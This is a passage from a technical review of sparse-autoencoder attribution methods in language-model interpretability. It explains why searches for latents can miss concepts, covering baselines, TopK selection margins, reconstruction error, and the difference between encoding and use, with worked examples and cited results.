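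Ye calls components "Hidden Heroes" if they rank much lower by gradient than by ablation, and "Gradient Bloats" if they rank much higher. On the reversal task, ablating Heroes reduced accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for Bloats. On the sorting task, ablating a single Bloat reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but ablating the Bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, which overstates the interaction because it compares a whole group with one component. If the effects simply added, ablating two Bloats would reduce accuracy by about 6.2 points and ablating four by about 12.4, both still much less than the joint loss.

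This is good evidence that components can be redundant in these models, but the redundant components' gradients were too high. Unlike the min example, the study therefore doesn't show redundancy causing false negatives. One likely reason is that the models often gave wrong answers on the longer lists, so their loss could still fall and redundant components could still have large gradients.

The Heroes are false negatives for a different reason. Ye measured the gradient with respect to each component's weights, whereas an attribution score uses the gradient with respect to its activation. On sorting, the weight gradients fell from 0.172 in layer 1 to 0.052 in layer 3, which lowered the ranking of later components regardless of their importance. An attribution score might not have this bias. In one training run, Ye also found a correlation of −0.445 between the gradient ranking and a ranking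 by activation patching, but this also used weight gradients.

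## Latents that are inactive or just below the selection cutoff

A dictionary leaves most of its latents inactive at any token. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined public dictionaries for Pythia-70M that select 16 of their 32,768 latents at each token and set the rest to zero. If the latent a researcher is looking for is inactive throughout the prompts, an attribution search with a zero baseline cannot return it, and the third premise of the argument from a null result fails.

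### Why an inactive latent scores zero

With a zero baseline, an inactive latent's distance from the baseline is zero, so its attribution score is zero however steep the slope. Integrated gradients and the second-order correction also give zero, because they multiply by the same distance. The exact effect of setting the latent to zero is zero too, so checking the score against an exact measurement would reveal no problem.

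The slope for an inactive latent is usually not zero, because it does not depend on whether the encoder selected the latent. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. The metric is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The dictionary has a latent L for false statements, which is inactive here, and the slope for L is −0.5. Switching L on with an activation of 4 would lower the metric by about 2, which might be enough to reverse the answer. But attribution with a zero baseline measures only the effect of removing a latent, so it gives L a score of zero because L is already inactive.

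Whether L's score of zero is a false negative depends on what the researcher wants to know. The score is correct if the question is which latents produced the agreement, since L contributed nothing to it, but misleading if the question is why the model failed to correct the user, or whether any latent could make it do so. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the plain gradient for finding latents to steer with, and attribution for finding the latents that caused a completion.

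Activity on relevant text is also a weak guide to how a latent affects the model's output when it is amplified. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent in a set of Gemma 2 dictionaries two ratings, both based on the vocabulary tokens closest to its decoder direction. The input rating measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent is active, and the output rating measures how well they match the latent's effect on what the model writes. Latents with high output ratings were significantly better for steering, while those with high input ratings were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This is a reason not to restrict the search to latents that are active on relevant prompts, though it doesn't show that the best latents for steering are inactive on them.

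Training can also make a latent less active, as happened to the latents OpenAI used to restore good behaviour. If one latent's activation had fallen to zero on the chosen prompts, a zero-baseline search in the misaligned model would have missed it.

### One latent, three baselines

A different baseline can give L a nonzero score. Suppose L is active on 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, always with an activation of 4, so its average activation is 0.04. Suppose its activation is also 4 on a contrasting prompt, the neutral question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

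| Baseline | Value | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Value on the contrasting prompt | 4 | −2 |

Averaging makes L's score nonzero, but so small that L would probably still rank too low for anyone to inspect. The problem is worse for rarer latents. If L were active on one token in 10,000, its score would be −0.0002. Averaging over prompts about true and false statements would give a score larger in magnitude, because L would be active more often.

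The contrasting prompt could give L a score near the top of the ranking. However, the researcher has to choose a prompt that activates L before knowing that L exists. Any latent inactive on both prompts still scores zero. The change from 0 to 4 is also large, so the score may have the curvature and saturation errors described earlier.

Marks and colleagues take the baseline from a second prompt when they have paired prompts, and use zero when they have single prompts. They used the zero baseline to look for the latents behind a classifier's decisions and to search for circuits behind thousands of automatically discovered behaviours. Those searches could not return a latent that was inactive on all the prompts, even if its inactivity explained the behaviour.

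A researcher without a second prompt could instead set each latent's baseline to its typical activation when active. This ranks inactive latents by slope times typical activation. But almost every latent then gets a nonzero score, and some scores will be large by chance. If the slopes in a dictionary of 32,768 latents were pure noise, the largest would still be about four standard deviations from zero. The researcher would need steering or another exact test to separate real effects from chance.

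### Scoring the decoder direction instead

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's encoder-free score avoids the encoder's threshold because it depends on x · vᵢ, not on the latent's activation. Suppose x · vᵢ is 1.5 for L on the Sydney prompt, against an average of 0.5, and the encoder activates L only above 2. L's activation is then zero, but its encoder-free score is (0.5 − 1.5) × (−0.5) = +0.5. The score is positive because x extends further than average in L's direction, which slightly lowers the metric.

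However, this method also scores latents that the encoder correctly left out. Activation vectors in Pythia-70M have 512 coordinates, so 32,768 decoder directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If another latent has an activation of 10 and the dot product of its direction with L's is 0.15, it alone adds 1.5 to x along L's direction. L would then get its score even if the prompt had nothing to do with falsehood. The score correctly estimates the effect of moving x along L's direction, but it doesn't show that L's concept is present.

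The method also helps only if x differs from its average along the latent's direction. If x · vᵢ equals its average, the distance is zero, so the score is also zero, even if turning the latent up would change the answer.

### When a search includes later dictionaries

In a search at one layer, the selection rule affects only the size of the edit, not the slope. But a search across several layers places a dictionary at each one, so it also matters how gradients pass through the dictionaries. If the program computes the reconstruction error by subtracting the dictionary's sum from the original vector, an ordinary backward pass gives every latent a gradient of zero, because raising a latent raises the sum and lowers the error by the same amount. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute gradients for the latents. They pass the gradient for the whole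 vector back to earlier layers unchanged, so the encoders of later dictionaries do not affect the scores of earlier latents.

Whether the encoder selects a latent matters when a researcher traces the effect of one latent on another. An attribution graph shows these effects as connections, whose strength depends on how fast the later latent's activation changes with the earlier one's. If the encoder has not selected the later latent, small changes leave its activation at zero, so the derivative is zero and the graph shows no connection. A larger change could still lift the latent past the cutoff and activate it.

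### How far a latent is from the cutoff

Li studied how often this happens. A latent's encoder score is the value that the encoder computes before it applies the selection rule. The latent's margin is the distance this score would have to move, with the others fixed, for the selection to change. In a TopK dictionary, if pⱼ is the encoder score of latent j and θₖ is the kth largest score, then

margin of j = pⱼ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if the encoder selected j

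margin of j = pⱼ − max(θₖ, 0) if it did not

The margin is positive for selected latents and negative for the rest. Suppose k is 2 and four latents have encoder scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. The encoder selects the first two, and the margins are 2.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −2. The second and third latents have almost the same encoder score, but the second has an activation of 3 and the third has an activation of 0. With a zero baseline and a slope of −0.5 for both, the second gets an attribution score of +1.5 and the third gets 0. A search at one layer can therefore miss a latent that narrowly missed selection.

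Suppose that removing a latent in an earlier layer lowers the second encoder score to 2.9 and raises the third to 3. The second latent's activation drops from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 3. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second latent falls to 2.9 and the third stays at 0. Its error is 98 per cent as large as the true change, although no encoder score moved by more than 0.1.

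Li tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M. At 512 tokens of ordinary text, Li set each active latent in the earlier layer to zero in turn. This changed which latents the later dictionary selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing each latent by a tenth instead changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

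When the set of selected latents changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in activations. Their activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their encoder scores.

In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, by contrast, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the change, even though at least one did so in 69 per cent of cases. A ReLU latent rises gradually from zero, so crossing the threshold causes no jump. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries were trained differently, but the jump in TopK latents follows from the TopK rule itself. JumpReLU latents also jump at their thresholds, though Li did not measure any.

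### Selecting again

Li's remedy, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives as the standard graph but applies them to every latent in the later dictionary:

1. Predict the change in each latent's encoder score, whether or not the encoder selected the latent.
2. Add the predicted changes to the original encoder scores.
3. Apply the TopK rule again to find the new activations.

In the example with four latents, this gives the right answer. Li proves that it always does, barring ties, when the part of the model between the two dictionaries responds linearly to the change. The remaining error in real models comes from curvature.

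The table gives the median error after setting one latent to zero. The error is relative to the size of the true change in activations, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Dictionaries | Rule | Original selection | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
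| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The margin graph also identified most of the latents that switched on. For the first pair in the table, 82 per cent of the latents it predicted would switch on did so, and these made up 83 per cent of all those that switched on. Choosing the latents closest to the cutoff found only 43 per cent, even when Li supplied the correct number to choose. Choosing those with the largest predicted increase found under 3 per cent. Predicting which latents an intervention might switch on therefore requires both the margin and the predicted change.

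The margin graph is a limited substitute for running the model. On a GPU, it took 10.3 milliseconds to compute 48 interventions at one token, compared with 2.9 milliseconds for exact recomputation. The margin graph also becomes less accurate when several latents change together. When Li removed all 16 active latents at once from the first pair's earlier dictionary, its error was 0.670, slightly higher than the standard graph's 0.631.

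### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

More accurate predictions of the latents did not give more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement with the dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Li predicted how an intervention at layer 3 would change the latents at layer 4, wrote the predicted activations back into the model with the layer 4 reconstruction error held at its original value, and ran the remaining layers. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the change that the intervention actually caused.

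| Activations written back at layer 4 | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random entering latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect. Using the exact activations was almost as bad, so mistakes in predicting the latents cannot be the main cause. When one latent replaces another, the dictionary's sum loses one direction and gains a different one, each with a length close to the cutoff, even though the model's activation vector may have barely changed. In the intact model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed.

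Many of the switches at the cutoff therefore reflect how the dictionary decomposes the activation vector more than how the model uses it. In this test, the entering latents accounted for only 8 per cent of the change in the output. An attribution graph that omits them may poorly represent which latents become active but still predict the output fairly well. The evidence on outputs comes from one task and one pair of dictionaries in a very small model.

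In a related experiment, Li predicted the activations of latents two layers after an intervention more accurately by passing gradients straight through the model than by going through the latents of an intermediate dictionary. The median relative error was 0.053 for the direct route. It was 0.884 when Li converted the standard graph's predicted changes in the middle dictionary back into an activation vector and continued from there, because this left out the change in the middle layer's reconstruction error. With the margin graph's predictions, it was 0.999.

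The cutoff also makes the result of a search depend on the dictionary's training run. Li trained pairs of dictionaries from six random starting points and tried to reproduce the connections among one pair's selected latents by combining latents from another pair. The combinations reproduced 85 per cent of the connections, measured by squared size, when they could include any of the other pair's latents, but 47 per cent when limited to its selected latents. Restoring the tenth of unselected latents nearest the cutoff closed 73 per cent of that gap, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth. A concept that one dictionary represents with selected latents may therefore depend partly on latents just below the cutoff in another, which a search limited to active latents would miss.

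## When the reconstruction error carries the effect

The fourth premise of the argument from a null result, that the concept affects the output through latents, can be false. A model's later layers take the whole activation vector x as input, including the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the dictionary leaves out. An attribution search ranks only the latents, so if the model represents a concept mostly in the error, the search can find nothing even when the gradients are accurate and the concept drives the behaviour.

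### Dividing the effect between latents and error

Attribution scores are additive, so the first-order effect of replacing the whole activation vector splits exactly among its parts. Let x′ be the replacement, with latent activations rᵢ and error ε′. Writing out both vectors in terms of the dictionary gives

g · (x′ − x) = Σᵢ (rᵢ − fᵢ)(vᵢ · g) + g · (ε′ − ε)

The sum is the latents' total attribution score, and the last term is the error's score. The constant b cancels because it is the same in both vectors. If the replacement is the zero vector, b does not cancel and adds a third term, −b · g. Computing the error's score requires no extra backward pass.

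Suppose that replacing x lowers the metric by 4.0 to first order, and that the latents' scores add up to −1.4 and the error's score is −2.6. The error then accounts for 2.6/4.0, or 65 per cent, of the effect, so even a researcher who read every latent on the list could explain at most 35 per cent.

Such percentages are easy to interpret only when the parts have the same sign. If the latents' scores added up to +1.0 and the error's score were −5.0, the error would account for 125 per cent of the total. The split is also exact only for the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang found that this estimate is much less accurate for the whole residual stream than for small components, so the true effect of replacing x may not be close to 4.0.

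### Why a small error can matter

The usual measure of a dictionary's error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared length of the errors divided by the total squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. For the public Pythia dictionaries that Li studied, FVU ranged from 0.063 to 0.217. Squaring makes these errors look small, since with an FVU of 0.15, the error's length is typically √0.15, or 39 per cent, of the activation vector's distance from the mean.

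The FVU can be much higher in other models and layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used public dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer for Gemma-2-2B, on prompts from six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. The FVU was 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.53 at layer 22.

The FVU also measures error across every direction in the activation space, whereas a behaviour depends on the direction of its gradient. An error of length 3 and a gradient of length 1 can have a dot product anywhere between −3 and 3, so a dictionary with a low FVU may still leave out what matters for one behaviour.

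*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another way in which a low FVU can be misleading. In some models, a single direction accounts for much of the variance, so a dictionary that reconstructs it accurately can have a low FVU despite a substantial error in everything else. For example, if that direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, and a dictionary captures it perfectly but misses half of the rest, the FVU is only 0.05. A concept outside the dominant direction would have a roughly even chance of being in the missing half.

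### Why searches hold the error fixed

Researchers usually add the error back when they run a model with a dictionary inserted, because otherwise the model's output would change before they had ablated anything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, computes the error on the original prompt and leaves it unchanged when setting a latent to zero. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does the same when removing groups of latents. Recomputing the error after each ablation would cancel the change to the latent, just as it cancels the latent's gradient.

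*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that adding the error back makes the model with the dictionary match the original model only on the prompt that supplied the error. The match doesn't measure how well the latents explain the behaviour. Even a dictionary with no latents would match, because the error would contain everything except the constant b.

Holding the error fixed isolates the effect of the chosen latent, but it also preserves any part of the concept that the error contains. If the model can still recover the concept from the rest of x, changing the latent may hardly affect the model's behaviour.

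### Missing latents and partial latents

Suppose again that a model agrees with a user's false statement and the metric is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The model represents falsehood by shifting x by 5 units along a direction u, and each unit lowers the metric by 0.4. The shift therefore lowers the metric by 2.0, which is not enough to stop the model from agreeing.

If the dictionary has no latent for falsehood and no other latent points along u, all 5 units are in the error. The search returns nothing about falsehood. It is right to conclude that the dictionary has no latent for falsehood, but wrong to conclude that the model does not represent it or that it has no influence on the answer.

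Alternatively, the dictionary may have a latent L for falsehood that captures only 40 per cent of it:

| Part of x | Units along u | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent L | 2 | +0.8 |
| Reconstruction error | 3 | +1.2 |
| Whole concept | 5 | +2.0 |

If the last latent the researcher inspects has a score of 1.0, L falls below the cut-off, although a latent for the whole concept would have been well above it. Even the conclusion "not in the dictionary" is wrong in this case. Using the exact effect instead of the score would not help, because the effect of removing L alone is 0.8.

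The miss can be worse if the later layers respond to a threshold. Suppose they lower the metric by 2.0 when x extends at least 2.5 units along u, and otherwise do nothing. Removing L leaves 3 units in the error, so L's exact effect is zero. L and the error are redundant, and ablating latents in groups of any size would not reveal this, because the error alone crosses the threshold.

A latent may capture only part of a concept because its activation is too small or because its decoder direction points only partly along u. Activations tend to be slightly too small. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from a set of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 were about 10 per cent shorter than the original vectors. Shrinkage that affected all latents equally would not change their ranking.

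Better training does not necessarily give every concept its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that even dictionaries that are optimal for their training objective can leave a concept in the error if it varies widely while each latent is off. Nested concepts can instead share a latent. If "labrador" is never present without "dog", an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" must fold the labrador direction into that latent. A search for "labrador" would then find no separate latent, and the effect would appear under "dog" rather than in the error.

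*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much of one direction's effect a few latents can reproduce. The researchers took a direction from a probe for truth and removed it from the residual stream at layer 20, which reversed the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. They then ablated sets of 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,384:

| Ablation | Statements with reversed behaviour (%) |
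|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 latents aligned with the probe and with large gradients | 12.1 |
| 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| Random latents | 0.7 |

The paper presents the 12.1 per cent as a success because so few latents reproduced two-thirds of the effect. But a third of the effect was still missing, even though the latents were selected using both the probe and the gradients. The comparison does not show whether that third comes from other latents or from the reconstruction error.

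### Circuits with and without the errors

Marks and colleagues tested directly how much a model's performance depends on the errors by allowing circuits to include errors as well as latents. To evaluate a circuit, they set each component outside it to that component's average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the full model). They ignored the first third of each circuit because the early layers mostly process specific words, which differed between the training and test sentences.

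About 100 latents and reconstruction errors were enough to recover most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 were enough for Gemma-2-2B. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from the circuits, performance fell severely and stayed limited even in large circuits. Removing only the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

One likely reason for the difference is that the residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far. If a dictionary for the residual stream leaves something out and the researcher removes the error, the later layers have no other way to get it. A dictionary for an MLP output covers only what one layer adds, and the rest of the stream bypasses it. The test also removed the errors at many layers together, so the damage could build up from layer to layer. The result therefore does not give the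 error's share at any single layer, which is the figure that matters for a search at that layer.

Marks and colleagues also ablated only a few nodes from the circuits while leaving every error in place, and this eliminated the models' performance on the task. So the errors could not produce the right verb on their own, and the circuits included the latents that were also needed. For a task like this one, the search succeeded despite a large error.

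*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has a similar result for the names task in Gemma-2-2B. With the errors held fixed, ablating the top-scoring 10 per cent of latents on each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. This is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because the ablation removed at least 1,000 of the more than 10,000 scored latents on each prompt, which could damage the model in ways unrelated to names.

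Both results concern simple patterns that are common in ordinary text, such as plural nouns. A dictionary has far fewer chances to learn latents for rare concepts, which researchers are more likely to need when looking for the cause of unusual behaviour.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show reconstruction errors as nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs at Anthropic with transcoders, dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict becomes an error node. An error node has connections to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a researcher tracing an effect backwards has to stop there.

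One of their examples is a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what in the request had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, because the prompt was so unlike typical text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also finds that dictionaries often have larger errors on inputs unlike the model's usual data. A null result on a jailbreak or other strange prompt is therefore weaker evidence of absence than one on ordinary text.

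Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph avoids the errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the words of the prompt, with the rest starting at error nodes.

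For one example prompt, they compared two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million latents:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence that begins at errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63 |

The replacement score is lower because a single error node excludes the whole path from the score. If 80 per cent of the input came from non-error nodes at every step, 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the influence would remain after three steps. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which may explain why their replacement score is so much lower even though their completeness is almost the same.

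Larger dictionaries improved both scores, but with diminishing returns. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million latents, still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

Later measurements show that the size of the errors is a poor predictor of their influence. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU but the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes the high score to that transcoder having more active latents, 452 per token compared with 360 for the two TopK versions, which gave the influence more paths around the errors.

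The scores also depend on the prompts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, though the cause is unknown. A dictionary's average score on other text may therefore be far from its score on the prompts used to study a behaviour.

These figures are also hard to compare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers use "dark matter" for both unexplained variance and the influence that passes through error nodes, although the two are not interchangeable. Neither is the same as the 65 per cent in the first example. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence from the absolute sizes of the connections, so positive and negative effects do not cancel, and they treat attention patterns as fixed. The split in the example keeps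 the signs and includes effects on attention.

A researcher can avoid reconstruction errors by searching the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that graphs built from all the MLP neurons have a replacement score of 1, because nothing is left out. The researchers used such graphs to find neurons related to distress and apology in Gemma 3 27B. However, a list of neurons is longer and harder to read than a list of latents. Marks and colleagues needed around 50,000 neurons to explain half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on subject-verb agreement.

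### What the error contains

A large error does not necessarily contain a concept missing from the dictionary. To look for structure in the errors of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vector x to the error vector. The part of the error that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. If the errors had been noise unrelated to x, it would have explained almost none.

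Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of 16,000 to one million latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. According to their fitted curve, the total FVU falls from about 0.31 to 0.22 over this range and would approach 0.186 as the dictionary grew without limit. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.12 across these sizes. Since only the linear error shrank as the dictionaries learned more concepts, they infer that the concepts not yet learned are mostly in the linear error.

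The larger dictionaries also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones. Repeating a failed search with a larger dictionary is therefore not an independent test, because its errors are likely to be large on the same tokens.

Training the dictionary on relevant text may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B with dictionaries trained on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general dictionaries' error contained linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. This is evidence that, in a specialised field, some of a general dictionary's error consists of missing latents.

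The opposite view is that part of the error contains no concepts to find. According to Engels and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, and suggested that activations contain denser structure, such as Gaussian noise. A sparse dictionary is bad at representing something present on every token, so this structure would add to the error even if the dictionary had missed no nameable latent.

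Engels and colleagues found some support for this view. They trained one new SAE on the linear part of a dictionary's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned concepts than the linear error, though it may still contain some.

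The nonlinear error affects what the model does, even if it is not made of concepts. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This result is an average over ordinary text, so each part's share of the improvement could be very different for a particular behaviour.

The error's attribution score helps distinguish noise from structure in a particular case. In a space with many dimensions, the dot product of the gradient with a random vector is usually close to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, where activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, it is typically about 1/√2304, or 2 per cent, of the maximum for vectors of those lengths. Its sign would also vary from prompt to prompt, so the average would be smaller still. An error that accounts for 65 per cent of an effect across many prompts,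 always in the same direction, is therefore very unlikely to be random noise. It could be a missing concept, dense structure, or the uncaptured parts of latents that the search has already found.

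## Concepts that are represented but not used on the chosen prompts

A search can also miss a concept when every score is accurate. The fifth premise of the argument from a null result is that the model uses the concept to produce the behaviour on the chosen prompts. If the model doesn't, the latent's exact effect is zero and a score of zero is correct. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from that score that the latent or the concept is absent.

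### A French latent in a sum

Suppose a model reads "Trois plus quatre égale", and the next token could be "7", "8", "sept" or "seven". Two latents are active on the last token, one for French text with an activation of 8 and one for "the answer is seven" with an activation of 2.

A researcher who wants to know how the model adds uses the logit of "7" minus the logit of "8" as the metric. The French latent raises both digits by the same amount, so its slope is zero. A researcher who wants to know why the model answers in French uses the logit of "sept" minus the logit of "seven". Now the French latent has a slope of 0.5, and the latent for seven raises both words equally. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

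| Latent | Activation | Score for "7" against "8" | Score for "sept" against "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| The answer is seven | 2 | −3 | 0 |

Both sets of scores come from the same forward pass, with the same activations, and differ only in the backward pass. The dictionary has a latent for French, and the model represented the language of the prompt, but someone who saw only the digit scores might conclude otherwise on either point.

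In a real model, the French latent's slope would rarely be exactly zero, but its score could easily rank below hundreds of others. The remedies for curvature and saturation wouldn't help, because they bring the score closer to the latent's exact effect, which is zero. Ablating all the French latents together wouldn't change the digits either. The researcher would find the latent only by changing the metric or the prompt.

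When a user asks the model to play along with a false statement, a latent for falsehood may be strongly active without affecting the choice between "Yes" and "No".

### Encoding and use

Researchers drew this distinction before they had SAEs, when their main tool was the probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from activation vectors. An accurate probe shows that the vectors encode the property, but not that later layers use it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) added that a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the vectors encode.

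Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe identifies. Their method, amnesic probing, removes that information and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As *Decodability is Not Causality* recounts, they found that how well a probe predicts a property need not correlate with how important that property is for the task.

If performance falls in an amnesic probing experiment, the removal may have destroyed something other than the property. For example, directions that distinguish French from English may also carry information about accents or word order. If performance doesn't fall, the model may have recovered the property from a trace that the probe could not detect. Amnesic probing is better evidence about use than a probe's accuracy, but the removal must take out the property and little else.

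### Why activation statistics do not determine an effect

Guo and colleagues analyse the gap between encoding and use mathematically. Many researchers choose latents by how their activations vary with the model's output on ordinary prompts, using correlations, differences between group averages, or probes. Guo and colleagues prove that these statistics generally cannot determine what intervening on a latent would do.

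The idea of the proof needs only two prompts, with activation vectors x₁ and x₂. Choose a direction v at right angles to x₁ − x₂, and compare the metric m with an altered version:

m′(x) = m(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

The extra term is zero at x₁, because x − x₁ is zero, and at x₂, because v is perpendicular to x₂ − x₁. Both versions therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and any statistic that uses only these activations and outputs is the same for both versions. But if a researcher adds εv to the activation vector, their outputs change by amounts that differ by εt. Since t can be any number, the data do not determine the size or even the sign of the effect.

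With n prompts, the activation vectors differ from one another in at most n − 1 directions. The effect of an edit is undetermined unless the edit lies entirely within those directions. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length. No group in their evaluation had more than 11 prompts, so each group covered at most ten directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Almost all of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered.

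The proof concerns what a researcher can infer from activations and outputs alone. Anyone with access to the model's weights can settle the question by computing the gradient. The proof also no longer applies if the prompts are varied enough to cover every direction, though a second result shows that statistics can still mislead in that case.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

The second result concerns a linear probe that predicts the metric from a latent. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average size of an edit gives a prediction of the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues prove that this prediction differs from the average attribution score by exactly three terms:

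probe's prediction − attribution score = S + O − C

S, the Stein residual, is the difference between the slope the probe fits across prompts and the model's average local slope. O, the omitted-variable term, arises because the probe's slope for the latent includes the effects of anything correlated with the latent. C, the edit-gradient covariance, arises when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the slope is steeper. It is zero for steering with a fixed edit, but not generally for ablation, which removes more where the latent is more active.

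Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column, which follows from the formulas, is the average exact effect over the prompts.

| Term | Values on the prompts | Metric | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | z is −1 or 1 | z³ | Add 1 to z | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| O | u and w are always equal | w | Add 1 to u | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | z is 0 or 2 | z²/4 | Set z to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

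In the last row, the probe's prediction happens to equal the exact effect, while the attribution score is twice as large because the slope changes on the way to zero. The identity explains how the probe and the gradient differ, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a large edit.

Only the middle row bears on a null result. There, u predicts the metric perfectly, but changing u has no effect on it. If u is the activation of a latent, ranking latents by correlation will put that latent first, while ranking them by attribution will put it last.

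### Tests on four pairs of model and SAE

Guo and colleagues then measured the gap on eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. For each task, they steered by small amounts with the latents that had the largest probe slopes. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the actual response, depending on the model, and it had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of latents. The attribution score had the right sign for all 380 latent–task pairs and was almost exactly the right size.

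Ablation is a harder test because the edits are larger. For single-latent ablations, the table breaks the earlier sign-agreement figure down by model and adds the correlation between predicted and exact effects.

| Model | Right sign, gradient (%) | Right sign, probe (%) | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
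| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The figures of 17 to 35 per cent, which are below the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing, understate how well probes can do. These probes took only the last token as input, while the ablations removed the latent at every token but the first. Whenever a latent was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong sign.

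They also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens in the prompt. These probes almost never predicted zero, but their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution score in 16 to 54 per cent of cases and still overstated its size. The weak design of the first probe therefore explains only part of the gradient's advantage.

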